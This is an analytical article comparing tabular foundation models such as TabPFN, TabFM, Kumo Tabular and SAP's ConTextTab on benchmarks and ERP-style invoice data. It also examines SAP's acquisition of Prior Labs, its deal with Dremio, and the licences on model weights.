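Elo ratings also depend on which methods are in the ranking, so a score of 1,800 in one report can't be compared with 1,800 in another. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that in June the TabArena leaderboard had five summary measures, with Elo as the main one and "improvability" second. Improvability is how much lower the error would be, on average, if the user picked the best method for each dataset. In Google's ranking, TabFM and LG's EXAONE-Tabular have almost the same Elo at predicting categories (1,768.6 and 1,768.0), but TabFM's improvability is 6.1% and EXAONE-Tabular's is 9.5%, so TabFM falls less far behind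 the best method on average.

### TabPFN's results since 2025

The 2025 *Nature* paper introduced TabPFN version 2, which Prior Labs says was the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. D'Hondt and colleagues, at Dutch and Polish universities, say it matches or outperforms tuned trees on small and medium-sized tables. Prior Labs says TabPFN-2.5, released later that year, matched ensembles that had taken four hours to tune.

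In May 2026 Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on TabArena. It also tested a commercial version with a "Thinking" mode, which spends extra computation on each dataset. Prior Labs reported these shares of wins:

| Opponent | TabPFN-3 | With Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees, tuned and combined) | Over 80% | Over 93% |
| AutoGluon 1.5, four hours | 56% | 69% |

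Google's figures support TabPFN-3's result against conventional models but not its narrow win over AutoGluon. In Kong and colleagues' ranking, AutoGluon 1.5 is 28 points ahead of TabPFN-3 at predicting categories and 15 points behind at predicting numbers. Google competes with Prior Labs, but it had no obvious reason to favour AutoGluon. TabPFN-3 and AutoGluon are probably about equally accurate, and TabPFN-3 needs far less time.

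Prior Labs published its TabPFN-3.5 results in September. On TabArena, the model scored 84 points above TabFM in a tenth of the time, and 130 points above AutoGluon 1.6 in a fifth of the time. The Thinking version ranked first among 89 methods. Prior Labs also reported first place on six other benchmarks, including ones for tables with text, linked tables and predicted distributions.

The lead didn't last long. In November Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, reported first place on eight benchmarks for a model from NVIDIA, the chipmaker. Six of the eight are benchmarks on which Prior Labs had claimed first place in September. (NVIDIA gave no result for the seventh, on linked tables.) The top of TabArena on 19 October looked like this:

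| Model | Elo | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo Tabular-L | 1,962 | 1,862–2,124 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,952 | 1,866–2,082 |

The intervals for NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular-L and LimiX-2, another tabular foundation model, overlap almost completely. Kumo Tabular-L won 49% of their direct comparisons, so the two are tied on accuracy, but it predicts about 36 times as fast. Kumo Tabular-L clearly leads TabPFN-3.5, winning 74% of direct comparisons.

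Qu and colleagues report that even the smallest Kumo Tabular model is more than 300 points above the best tuned tree-based models and conventional neural networks in the ranking. Under the ranking's formula, a model with a 300-point lead should win about 85% of comparisons.

### The rivals

Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, developed TabICL. Prior Labs adapted TabICL's row compression for TabPFN-3. In Prior Labs' September tests on four benchmarks, the TabPFN-3.5 family beat the second version of TabICL 80% to 98% of the time. In a separate study, d'Hondt and colleagues looked for a single model that could both classify rows and generate realistic new ones, for example to fill out a small dataset. Across 29 datasets, TabICL was the best choice at all but the smallest computing budgets.

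Google's TabFM has 409 million parameters, nearly twice as many as TabPFN-3.5. It alternates between comparing values down each column and across each row before it compresses the rows. D'Hondt and colleagues explain that this takes more computation but improves the predictions. In Google's tests, TabFM won 76% of the time against TabPFN-3 and 72% of the time against AutoGluon 1.5. Google trained it on tables of at most 16,384 rows and 100 columns, and says larger tables are the next step.

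Kumo Tabular builds on the second version of TabICL. Its developers changed one part of the design at a time and measured the effect. The most valuable change to the network was alternating between columns and rows, as TabFM does, but a second stage of training on longer and more realistic artificial tables helped more.

Training the largest Kumo Tabular model took about 11,600 graphics-card hours, or just over a week on the 64 cards NVIDIA used. Many companies and some universities can afford that. The methods are also public, and each team borrows from the others. Prior Labs, for example, adapted TabFM's way of representing numbers for TabPFN-3.5. No company is therefore likely to stay ahead for long on accuracy alone.

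Several of the seven authors behind TabArena, the main benchmark, have also worked on tabular foundation models. Frank Hutter co-founded Prior Labs, and at least three others contributed to the TabPFN-3 report. Another, David Holzmüller, is an author of the Kumo Tabular report. There is no sign that this has tilted the ranking towards TabPFN, since competitors have overtaken it. The ranking is more likely to be distorted by developers designing their models with the same 51 datasets in mind. NVIDIA measured its design changes on 36 of them, although it kept one change that slightly lowered the TabArena score because it helped on other data.

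### New customers, later dates and very large tables

TabArena's splits between training and test data are mostly unlike the conditions in which a company makes predictions. When a test holds out invoices at random, the model can use June's payments to predict May's. A company forecasting payments can use only past data, and its customers may change their habits when interest rates rise.

BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Hutter helped create, includes such cases. Of its 142 datasets, 21 have temporal splits, in which the held-out rows come later than the labelled ones. Another 18 have grouped splits, in which the held-out rows come from a group the model has not seen, such as a new country or a newly acquired subsidiary. The largest dataset has about a million rows. According to Prior Labs, even the best foundation models fell behind tuned conventional models in BeyondArena's tests on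 these splits, on tables with very many rows or columns, and on tables with text.

TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap. In Prior Labs' tests it came first on BeyondArena as a whole, but tuned conventional neural networks were still more accurate on grouped, temporal and large datasets. Many of the temporal datasets are also large, so it is hard to tell which property puts TabPFN-3.5 behind. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the neural networks on grouped and temporal datasets. The result on grouped data is less certain than the others because, for some of those datasets, Prior Labs departed slightly from BeyondArena's procedure and gave its models each row's group as an input.

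NVIDIA found the same weaknesses. Kumo Tabular-L leads BeyondArena, with a 67% win rate against TabPFN-3.5, but it ranks lowest on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 labelled rows. When a table has more than 200,000 rows, the model uses only a sample of them for each pass. d'Hondt and colleagues also found that foundation models were the strongest classifiers but struggled with large tables.

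These results seem to conflict with Prior Labs' claim in May that TabPFN-3 leads on tables of up to a million rows. The company based that claim on 13 datasets it chose itself, four of which had temporal splits. TabPFN-3 beat gradient-boosted trees on them, even when the trees were tuned for eight hours. But the comparison covered only three tree programs and TabICL, and left out the tuned neural networks that lead on BeyondArena's large tables. A company with a million invoices should therefore include a tuned neural network in its own comparison.

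Some changes over time are easier to handle than others. After a few years of inflation, new invoices may be larger than any in the labelled rows. Prior Labs has released separate versions of TabPFN-3 for data outside the familiar range. According to the company's *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, they use the same network and change only how the software rescales the numbers beforehand. This may help with larger invoices, but it gives the model no information about other changes, such as a customer's new owner who pays everything late.

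Forecasting future values in a time series, such as next month's cash balance, is a separate task with its own specialised models. In May Prior Labs compared a version of TabPFN-3 for time series with other models on 100 such tasks. The TabPFN-3 version's error was 43% lower than that of a simple forecast that repeats last season's values. Chronos-2, a model built for time series, had an error 47% lower than the simple forecast's and took 0.8 seconds, compared with 235 seconds for TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3.5 has since improved on the TabPFN-3 result without special training for time series.

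In May, RelGNN was still more accurate than Prior Labs' TabPFN-Rel on linked tables like those in an ERP system. RelGNN is a network that users train separately for each database. By September, TabPFN-Rel ranked first on RelArena-α, a set of 21 prediction tasks on linked tables, but its lead was small, with a 57% win rate against its closest competitor. Prior Labs' staff also helped create that benchmark.

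### Very small tables

Foundation models have their clearest advantage where data are scarce. In *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets*, Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN on 31 sets of soil measurements from fields and farms, each with between 30 and 460 samples. TabPFN was the most accurate overall at predicting acidity, clay content and organic matter, ahead of linear models, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and several other neural networks. Barkov and colleagues, none of whom works for Prior Labs, recommend it as the new default in their field. The soil tables contained only numbers, though, while a typical invoice table also has customer names, countries and product codes.

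TabPFN also gets worse with fewer examples, so its advantage is relative. With 10% to 50% of the rows and the small correction Zeldes developed for this problem, TabPFN-3 still won 81% of the time against XGBoost with all the rows. Zeldes used XGBoost's standard settings, and tuning would have made it stronger.

In Liu and Zhang's study of yogurt purchases, TabPFN's advantage over the standard Bayesian method was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. Training the model further on other people's choices helped for shoppers with shorter histories. If the same pattern holds for a supplier's customers, a few dozen past invoices from Hallam would be enough for a useful forecast, while the forecast for a customer with two invoices would depend mostly on how other customers pay.

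### People who alter their data

A model that is accurate in tests can still fail once people know what earns a good result. Lv and colleagues found that TabPFN became less accurate and produced more false positives as more applicants altered their details. For a lender, a false positive is a loan to someone who should not have received it.

Lv and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the network unchanged. It estimates how people would alter their data in response to the model and adds altered examples to the labelled rows. If applicants tend to overstate their income by a tenth, the added rows pair past applicants' inflated incomes with their true outcomes. In the tests, this made predictions more accurate than those of plain TabPFN and of older methods. It also required less computation than retraining a model each time people changed their behaviour. The lender still has to guess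 what applicants can change and by how much, and a wrong guess would produce misleading examples.

### Detecting unreliable predictions

A company can check a model's probabilities against past outcomes. Among invoices with a predicted 75% chance of late payment, about three-quarters should be paid late. If only half are, the model is overconfident. This check takes time and requires many settled invoices, so researchers have looked for warning signs inside the network.

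Hu and Ghelichi, who work in risk management at TD Bank, part of the group that Prior Labs names as a user, studied TabPFN version 2 in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026). They generated artificial datasets with known probabilities for each outcome and made them gradually harder. At each of the model's 12 layers, they treated the rows as points and linked each point to its four nearest neighbours. On easy datasets the points formed a few groups that lasted through many layers, while on hard ones they broke into many small groups that soon disappeared.

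The more fragments there were, the larger the average error in TabPFN's probabilities tended to be. Over 45 runs on one type of dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's confidence was off by an average of 2 percentage points on the easiest datasets and 24 on the hardest.

A bank can therefore use the method to detect when a whole dataset is difficult for TabPFN. The method doesn't identify which predictions are wrong, so an agent couldn't use it to decide whether to trust the forecast for invoice 4104. Hu and Ghelichi also tested it only on artificial data and an older version of the model. For now, comparing forecasts with past outcomes is more dependable.

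### Can a language model predict from the text of a table?

SAP argued in May that companies need models like TabPFN because large language models have only a rudimentary grasp of tables and numbers. The simplest way to predict with a language model is to paste in the invoices as text and ask how late the next one will be. Researchers tried this in 2023 with TabLLM, which turned each row into a sentence.

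Large tables take too many tokens for a language model to read easily. If an invoice takes 40 tokens, 10,000 invoices take 400,000 and a million take 40 million. TabPFN-3 compresses each invoice into one token before comparing invoices. It was also trained entirely to predict missing values in tables, whereas a language model is trained mainly to continue text.

"Rudimentary" may still be too harsh a word for language models' grasp of numbers. Kong and colleagues cite research showing that language models develop internal representations of the size of numbers, and TabFM represents numbers in a similar way. A language model can also use knowledge that a table of numbers lacks. For example, it can infer from a note saying the goods arrived broken that the customer will probably dispute the bill. When there are only a few past invoices, such knowledge might matter more than the statistical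 patterns in them.

SAP's claim is plausible for tables with thousands of rows, but the TabArena ranking isn't evidence for it. Prior Labs notes that in September TabArena's top ten methods were all tabular foundation models or automated systems such as AutoGluon. These methods are all built for tables, so the ranking doesn't show how they compare with a language model that reads rows as text.

### Agents that write their own prediction code

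A more serious objection to SAP's argument is that a language model working as an agent can, instead of guessing, write a program that cleans the table, trains gradient-boosted trees, checks the errors on held-out rows and tries again. The program does the arithmetic, so how well the language model handles numbers hardly matters.

Google tested a combination of the two. In a system called TabFM-Auto, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash writes code around TabFM, whose parameters stay fixed. It works as follows:

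1. Gemini starts with a program that simply runs TabFM on the table.
2. It changes the program, for example by adding a column or choosing different rows as examples.
3. The system measures the new program's error on part of the labelled data. Gemini has no access to the final test rows.
4. Gemini reads the results and any error messages, and makes another change.
5. After 96 attempts or six hours, Gemini picks one of the three best programs for the final test.

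TabFM-Auto gained 172 Elo points over plain TabFM when predicting categories and 337 when predicting numbers. It reduced the error on 41 of the 51 datasets, and on ten of them by more than 10%. The average reduction was 3.8% for categories and 2.7% for numbers. Most of the improvement came from new columns. For a dataset on the noise of aircraft wings, Gemini added two standard quantities from fluid dynamics. In hospital data, it grouped detailed diagnosis codes into broader chapters. With invoices, an agent might add the total that Hallam owes.

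Part of the gain may come from memory, because many benchmark datasets have been public for years and Gemini's training data may include other people's analyses of them. The training data would not include analyses of a company's private ERP tables, although it would still cover general facts about invoices and payment terms.

TabFM remained the main predictor in the experiment, so the results don't show how well Gemini would do with trees alone. AutoGluon gives a rough idea, since an agent can install and run it with a few lines of code. In Prior Labs' tests, TabPFN-3.5 was 130 points more accurate than AutoGluon 1.6 and took a fifth of the time. An agent could narrow that gap by adding useful columns, but the same columns could also improve TabPFN's predictions.

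The better choice on speed and cost depends on how often a company asks the same question. A tabular model can answer a new question about a few thousand invoices in seconds, without any calls to a language model. A six-hour search through dozens of rewritten programs isn't worthwhile if an agent only needs to find which of this week's 40 invoices need a reminder. It is worthwhile for a forecast that runs every night for a year, because the finished program can run again without Gemini.

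The best results in Google's tests came from using both kinds of model together. Two of Prior Labs' founders, Hollmann and Hutter, had already explored this combination in 2023 with CAAFE, a method in which a language model suggests new columns for a table. Agents that write code give companies another way to use a dedicated tabular model. They also make it easier to switch between tabular models, because an agent that can call TabPFN can call TabFM or Kumo Tabular just as well.

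## Why SAP bought Prior Labs when it had its own tabular model

If companies can switch between tabular models so easily, it isn't obvious why SAP paid about €0.4 billion for Prior Labs when SAP already had its own model. SAP (2024) was promoting a model for tables, the SAP Foundation Model, two years before the deal closed. In 2025 its researchers published another, ConTextTab. SAP then launched SAP-RPT-1 (short for relational pretrained transformer), which the trade site Techzine identifies as ConTextTab under a commercial name. Versions 1.5 and 1.6 followed, and SAP announced 2.0 in October 2026. SAP sells the model in two sizes, a standard one for speed and a large one for accuracy.

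### How ConTextTab uses words

Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *ConTextTab*, kept most of the network of TabPFN version 2 and changed what goes into it:

1. A small language model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The same language model converts the column's name, and ConTextTab adds the result to every cell in the column.
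3. Dates enter as day, month and year, so the model can learn both their order and the effect of recurring holidays.
4. Numbers enter on a common scale, after the software has cut off the most extreme 2% at each end.

Artificial tables like those used to train TabPFN contain no meaningful words, so SAP's researchers needed real tables. They used T4, a public subset of a larger collection gathered from GitHub and the web. After they discarded tables with fewer than 150 rows, 2.18 million remained, typically with 750 rows and nine columns. Training took 4 to 12 days on one graphics card.

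SAP has described the training data differently. *SAP Unveils RPT-1, a Tabular Model for Enterprise Business Predictions* (The Letter Two, 2025) quotes a company representative as saying the model "is trained on data that we have access to" and referring to SAP's products in all lines of business. That suggests the model was trained on ERP records, but the paper describes only public tables. SAP may have added business data for the commercial versions.

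The text in the tables improved accuracy. When Spinaci and colleagues replaced the column names with "col1", "col2" and so on, accuracy on a set of text-rich tables fell by about one percentage point, and the version with real names won 92% of comparisons. Replacing the text in the cells with arbitrary category numbers lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Adding training tables beyond about 100,000 helped little, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in T4.

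### What each model makes of "payment terms"

Suppose the invoice table has a column called "payment terms", and different clerks have filled it in differently. The core TabPFN model doesn't use the column's name and treats each distinct entry as a category:

| Entry | TabPFN's core model | ConTextTab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net 30 | Category 1 | Embedding for a payment period |
| 30 days net | Category 2 | Embedding close to that of "Net 30" |
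| Net 45, on a new invoice only | A category with no past outcomes | Embedding close to both of the above |
| Z030 | Category 4 | Embedding of an unfamiliar string |

ConTextTab should have the advantage when the table is short or the entries are rare. It can apply what it has learned from "Net 30" to "30 days net" straight away, whereas TabPFN needs enough settled invoices with each entry to learn that the two have similar outcomes. When there are thousands of invoices for each, the wording adds little.

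The words in a table can also be misleading. "Net 30" and "Net 90" look alike as text, so their embeddings may be close together, although Net 90 gives a customer 60 more days to pay. Staff may have used the payment terms column for something else, such as notes on discounts. The code Z030 might mean 30 days or the thirtieth entry in a list.

Codes matter most in practice because SAP's ERP software uses them to record payment terms. ConTextTab can't get meaning from a code such as Z030 unless someone first adds its description from another table. The semantic layer that SAP is building with Dremio could supply these descriptions, which would make SAP-RPT more useful than it is on raw ERP tables.

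The difference between the two product lines has also narrowed. Prior Labs' commercial version, TabPFN-3.5 Plus, takes text columns directly.

### Is SAP's model better on business data?

In the May announcement, SAP's technology chief Herzig said that SAP had built SAP-RPT-1 to prove its case "for enterprise data", while Prior Labs had a leading model on public benchmarks. This suggests that SAP-RPT is meant for SAP's business data and Prior Labs' TabPFN for any table.

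The best test of that division comes from SAP. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026) compares ConTextTab with TabPFN-2.6, the version Prior Labs had when SAP announced the deal. It also tests TabICL, the rival model from Inria, with CASE, the researchers' own add-on. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy at predicting categories. The second is R², the share of the variation in a number that the model accounts for.

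| Benchmark | ConTextTab | TabPFN-2.6 | TabICL with CASE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARTE (rich in text) | 77.1% / 72.4% | 70.7% / 59.9% | 81.0% / 77.5% |
| TextTab (rich in text) | 84.4% / 58.8% | 81.5% / 63.8% | 85.7% / 68.2% |
| TabArena (mostly numbers) | 87.6% / 77.8% | 88.7% / 80.5% | 88.3% / 78.5% |

ConTextTab was clearly better on CARTE and TabPFN was better on TabArena, as expected from their division of labour. The TextTab results fit this division less well, because ConTextTab predicted categories better than TabPFN but numbers worse.

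CASE did best on both text-rich benchmarks. It uses a language model that SAP's researchers trained further on tables. The language model first reads a sample of 128 rows so that it can interpret each further row in the context of the table. CASE then condenses the language model's representation of each row into 32 extra columns for the tabular model. On text-rich tables, this add-on improved all five tabular models the researchers tried, including TabPFN-2.6 and ConTextTab. SAP can therefore add text understanding to almost any tabular model, which weakens the case for keeping a separate one for business data.

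Newer versions of TabPFN weaken it further. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on STRABLE, a benchmark of 108 tables with text such as names, addresses and notes. All versions of TabPFN-3.5 did significantly better than the models in the earlier published results, including those with built-in text handling such as SAP-RPT-1. Prior Labs took its rivals' scores from the STRABLE paper, so the comparison probably left out later versions of SAP's model.

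None of these benchmarks consists of ERP records. For business use, SAP's product page claims up to twice the prediction quality of "narrow AI models" and 3.5 times that of language models. But SAP says in a footnote that these numbers are "assumed" for a consumer-goods company with €1 billion in revenue and 2,000 employees. They look like marketing estimates and shouldn't count as test results.

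### Why ERP data are harder than benchmark tables

TabArena gives a model one table that is already assembled, but an ERP system splits even a single document across several. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) gives the example of purchase orders, for which SAP keeps one row per order in a table called EKKO and one row per item in another called EKPO. SAP stores customers, addresses, deliveries and payments in other tables.

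Combining linked tables is easy to get wrong. Suppose invoice 4104, for €5,600, is linked to three deliveries and two complaints. A simple join produces six rows, one for each combination of delivery and complaint, so a program that adds up the amounts gets €33,600. To keep one row per invoice, an analyst has to summarise the linked tables first, for example as the number of complaints and the date of the last delivery. Ten numerical columns in a linked table, four kinds of summary and three time periods already give 120 possible new columns. Each summary also loses information. A count of complaints, for example, doesn't show whether Hallam complained about these goods or last year's.

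SAP has published a real example. Klein, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, released sales records from one company's ERP system, covering 500,908 orders and 2.3 million order items from 2018 to 2020. The data have most of the problems that benchmark designers usually remove:

- The items include 187,562 different product codes.
- Two sales offices account for 99% of the orders, and at least 39 others share the rest.
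- Staff typed in many of the entries, and they sometimes made mistakes, left fields blank or handled the same case differently.
- Categories such as sales groups changed over the three years.

One task in SALT is to predict the payment terms of a new order, so that the software can fill in the field for the clerk. Klein and colleagues scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the correct answer is the model's first choice, ½ if it is the second, and so on. A model that ranks the correct terms first, second and fourth on three orders scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. Always suggesting the most common terms scored 0.23, XGBoost 0.57 and the best model, CARTE, 0.62. On another task, predicting the sales office, always guessing the most common one scored 0.99, so a high score on that task is little evidence that a model is good.

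The researchers didn't tune the models, and they tested neither ConTextTab nor TabPFN. They encrypted the entries to protect the company's privacy, so a model that relies on the meaning of words could use only the column names. SALT is the right kind of data for judging SAP's division of labour, but a fair test would need readable descriptions.

*RelBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for linked tables, includes SALT. Prior Labs' TabPFN-Rel leads a ranking that uses only the first version of RelBench, which doesn't include SALT, so its first place is evidence about linked tables in general, not about SAP's.

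Published results on linked tables are also hard to compare, as Hayler, Flöge and colleagues found when they built that ranking in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026). Some researchers froze the database on a fixed date, while others let their models use everything recorded up to each prediction. With invoices, the first group might forecast December's payments from data up to June, and the second from data up to November. On a database of motor-racing results, freezing the database lowered one model's ROC AUC by more than ten points and raised its error when predicting numbers by over 40%. In another published comparison, a tree-based model scored no better than chance because its test data consisted entirely of missing values.

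TabPFN-Rel flattens linked tables into one, which SAP is trying to avoid. According to Tredger, SAP-RPT-2.0 will work directly with several tables and also detect anomalies. If working directly with linked tables gives good results on ERP data, it would be a much better reason to keep a second model than text handling.

### SAP's reasons for buying

Sean Kask, SAP's chief AI strategy officer, explained the purchase at a conference in Turin in October (Constantin, 2026, *Why SAP bet €1bn on Prior Labs*). Kask argued that tables hold about 20% of business data but generate 80% of a company's value, and that the big AI labs concentrate on language models. SAP had been building its own tabular models for a couple of years and uses one of them, SAP-RPT-1, in production. It chose Prior Labs because the startup's TabPFN model led the TabArena benchmark, the startup was already applying the model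 to cancer diagnosis and bank transactions, and the two companies were doing research together.

Kask's further claim that language models mathematically cannot handle tables goes too far, since CASE depends on a language model that SAP's own researchers trained to predict missing table values. There is better support for the weaker claim that tabular models can outperform language models on tables. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) compared Google's TabFM with a language model fine-tuned for accounting research at predicting whether and how companies' earnings would change the next year. TabFM was more accurate and needed less computing. It also beat several tree-based models, though some of those were faster.

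The TabArena lead was a good reason to buy Prior Labs in May, but a poor one by the time Kask spoke. NVIDIA (2026) had introduced Kumo Tabular nine days earlier, and that model led the ranking by 19 October. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's new model led TabArena's single models. If SAP had paid €0.4 billion for first place, it would have held it for about four months after the deal was announced. The purchase makes more sense as a way to hire a team that can keep producing competitive models.

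SAP had three other options:

SAP could have afforded the computing to build a better model alone, since ConTextTab needed one graphics card for less than two weeks. But it lacked Prior Labs' experience with artificial training tables, which give TabPFN its strength on numbers. Spinaci and colleagues had found that adding more real tables brought little improvement, and they described combining artificial data with an understanding of words as an open problem. SAP might have caught up by hiring, but few researchers have this experience, and many of them were in Freiburg.

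**Licensing.** SAP is used to selling other companies' models, and offers more than 70 AI models in Joule Studio, its tool for building agents. Kumo, which makes models for linked tables, announced a partnership that would let SAP customers try them on SAP's platform. Prior Labs also distributes through other companies, including AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which lists TabPFN-3-Plus in its marketplace. The risk of licensing is that a supplier changes its prices or plans, or gets a new owner. Kumo's name is now on NVIDIA's tabular models, which suggests that Kumo has a new owner.

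Instead of buying Prior Labs, SAP could have added its own handling of text and linked tables to whichever open model was most accurate at the time, as far as the licences allowed. CASE did best with TabICL, an open model that SAP doesn't own. This approach would have been the cheapest option and would have suited a field in which the lead changes every few months. But SAP would have had no say in what the models' developers worked on next, and they have little reason to concentrate on ERP data.

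Buying Prior Labs is easier to justify if SAP wants years of research on its own kind of data, which outsiders can't do without access to that data. If SAP only wanted accuracy on today's benchmarks, it could have licensed a model or used an open one. The deal also suited Prior Labs' founders, because Hutter and his colleagues wanted long-term funding and a direct route into SAP's products.

That argument only works if the two research teams work together. Futurum Group's *SAP Completes Prior Labs Acquisition to Advance Structured Data AI* warns SAP against duplicating research it has already done for SAP-RPT-1. So far the teams have worked separately. Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September, and SAP announced SAP-RPT-2.0 six weeks later. SAP also advertises both models for much the same tasks, such as predicting supplier risk.

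### From an invoice to a reminder

In SAP's design, a prediction about invoice 4104 would reach the credit controller like this:

1. Business Data Cloud supplies the settled invoices and the open one, with useful columns from the linked tables.
2. An application sends these rows to AI Core and specifies which column to predict.
3. AI Core runs SAP-RPT or TabPFN and returns the prediction. SAP-RPT can add a confidence interval and the next most likely answers.
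4. A Joule agent uses the prediction to draft a reminder or leave the customer alone, and a person approves the result where the company requires it.

Choosing the rows in the second step takes some skill, because a large company may have millions of invoices and ConTextTab covers at most 65,536 rows by default. It uses up to 8,192 labelled rows in each of eight samples and averages the results. SAP planned to release a service in late 2026 that selects both the rows and the model automatically.

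The last step needs a rule as well as a prediction. If a reminder costs €4 in staff time and saves €10 on average when the customer would otherwise have paid late, it is worth sending when the probability of late payment is above 40%. Hallam would therefore get a reminder whether the model put its probability at 70% or 75%. Small gains in accuracy affect only invoices near the threshold, so for many companies, getting the right columns to the model matters more than which of SAP's two models they use.

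A partner's add-on for S/4HANA Cloud, SAP's current ERP system, already covers every step from prediction to planning for a different task, demand forecasting. According to its listing on SAP's site, TabPFN forecasts demand for each product, and a planner can correct the sales history or override the forecast for any period. The released forecast is then used to calculate what the company needs to make and buy. The add-on stores the planner's changes separately, so the company can check later whether they improved the forecast.

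### What SAP has delivered

TabPFN-3.5 Plus became available in AI Core on 15 September, two months after SAP completed the purchase and a day after Prior Labs published its technical report. That is quick for a company of SAP's size, probably in part because AI Core already ran models from other suppliers. In the announcement, SAP (2026) says the model handles missing values, mixed data types and columns with thousands of product codes without preparation. SAP does not mention Joule or Business Data Cloud, the other two places where it had promised Prior Labs' models, so for now developers have to connect the model to their agents and data themselves.

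SAP-RPT is due to run on the International Space Station by early 2027, on a computer from the hardware company HPE. It will look for anomalies in sensor data, predict failures and fill in missing readings. The test hasn't started, but Bown (2026), in *From Orbit to Enterprise*, quotes an SAP vice president who calls it "proof that tabular AI on SAP works at the edge of possibility". Bown, a marketing chief at SAP, also writes that SAP-RPT is about 50,000 times as energy-efficient as leading language models, but doesn't name the task. A successful test would show that the model runs reliably on limited power and with an unsteady connection, but would give little evidence of how well it predicts late payments. SAP-RPT is also an odd choice under SAP's division of labour, because sensor readings aren't business data and would seem to be a job for TabPFN.

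SAP's announcements of TabPFN-3.5 Plus and the space station project list uses such as cash-flow forecasts and supplier risk, but they give no measured results from customers, such as smaller forecast errors or faster payments. TabPFN-3.5 Plus is less than three months old, so its lack of results is unsurprising. SAP-RPT-1 has been on the market for about a year and SAP uses it in production, so SAP should be able to publish a comparison with the forecasting methods its customers used before.

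## What stays open and what SAP controls

SAP promised customers "a single open platform" when it announced the Dremio deal in May. "Open" can refer here to a file format, a program's code, a trained model or access to the data in SAP's systems, and a customer can have any one of these without the others.

An open format such as Iceberg lets any program read and write the files, but the engine that writes them may still be closed source.

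TabPFN's code is open source, so anyone may read, change and run it. But it can't predict anything without the model's weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, and these have a separate and much stricter licence.

Downloadable weights let a company run a trained model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Permission to download the weights doesn't necessarily include permission to use the model commercially.

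An open standard doesn't give a company's own software the right to read or change data in the company's SAP systems. CAP, SAP's framework for building applications, supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. But SAP warns in CAP's documentation that this is not an approved way for agents to reach the programming interfaces (APIs) of SAP's own applications.

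For the technology in the two deals, the position is as follows:

| | Who controls it | What others may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow | Apache Software Foundation | Use, change and sell the code |
| Dremio's commercial engine | SAP | Use it under a contract |
| TabPFN's code | Prior Labs, which SAP owns | Use, change and sell the code |
| TabPFN weights, version 2 | Prior Labs | Use them in business, with credit to Prior Labs |
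| TabPFN weights, versions 2.5 to 3.5 | Prior Labs | Test them and do research |
| Access to SAP's applications | SAP | Connect by the routes SAP permits |

### Dremio without SAP

SAP acquired Dremio's engineers, who contribute to Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow, but it didn't acquire the projects. Under the Apache License, nobody can withdraw permission to use code the projects have already released. Contributors from other companies could reject a change that suited only SAP's products.

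SAP decides what its own engineers work on. It said in May that it would keep investing in the three projects, but did not commit to an amount or a time period. Iceberg could continue without SAP's support because many large vendors depend on it. Polaris is more vulnerable to a cut in that support, since Dremio co-created it and it became a full Apache project only in February.

SAP alone decides how Dremio's commercial engine develops. Forrester warns that Dremio customers who don't use SAP are losing a neutral supplier, and that Dremio's plans now depend on SAP's plans for Business Data Cloud. SAP has less reason than an independent Dremio did to improve a connection to a rival's ERP system. SAP promised to keep selling Reltio separately for the foreseeable future, but made no such promise about Dremio when it announced that deal.

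SAP is unlikely to drop these customers suddenly, since they were part of what it paid for. Slow neglect is a more realistic risk, and how much it matters depends on how a company uses Dremio. A company that mainly queries Iceberg tables can open the same files with another engine. One that relies on federated queries across a dozen outside databases would have to replace Dremio's connectors and query planner.

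### What companies may do with TabPFN

Anyone may use the TabPFN code commercially under the Apache License 2.0. The weights for versions 2.5, 2.6, 3 and 3.5 have non-commercial licences, according to the *TabPFN* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The software uses version 3.5 by default, so a developer who checks only the code's licence could easily break the licence for the weights.

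Prior Labs explains in its documentation what the licences for versions 3 and 3.5 mean for companies. Applied to a supplier's invoices, the rules work out like this:

| Use of the downloaded weights | Allowed without a commercial licence? |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting past invoices to explore what the model can do | Yes |
| Deciding which customers get a reminder | No |
| Comparing TabPFN with a rival to choose a supplier | No |
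| Making forecasts for a client | No |
| Training a small commercial model on TabPFN's predictions | No |

The ban on using test results to choose a supplier is surprisingly strict. A company may test the model on its own invoices, but it needs a commercial licence if the results influence its budget or its choice of product. It would therefore need one for the most useful test a finance department could run, which is comparing the model with gradient-boosted trees to decide which to adopt. Prior Labs would presumably not object to a test that led to a sale, but a careful company would ask permission first.

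TabPFN-3.5 has downloadable weights, but its licence forbids commercial use. Prior Labs calls the release "open-source", though that restriction means it doesn't meet the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains.

SAP didn't introduce these restrictions. TabPFN-2.5 came out in 2025, and Prior Labs' *TABPFN-2.6 License v1.0* (2026) dates from March, before SAP announced the deal. Under the 2.6 licence, Prior Labs can end a user's rights at any time by giving notice, and the user must then delete all copies of the model. The licences for later versions may differ on this point, so researchers who build long projects on the weights should check them.

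Companies can still use the version 2 weights commercially for free. That model is much less accurate than the current one and was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows, but it is enough for many small firms.

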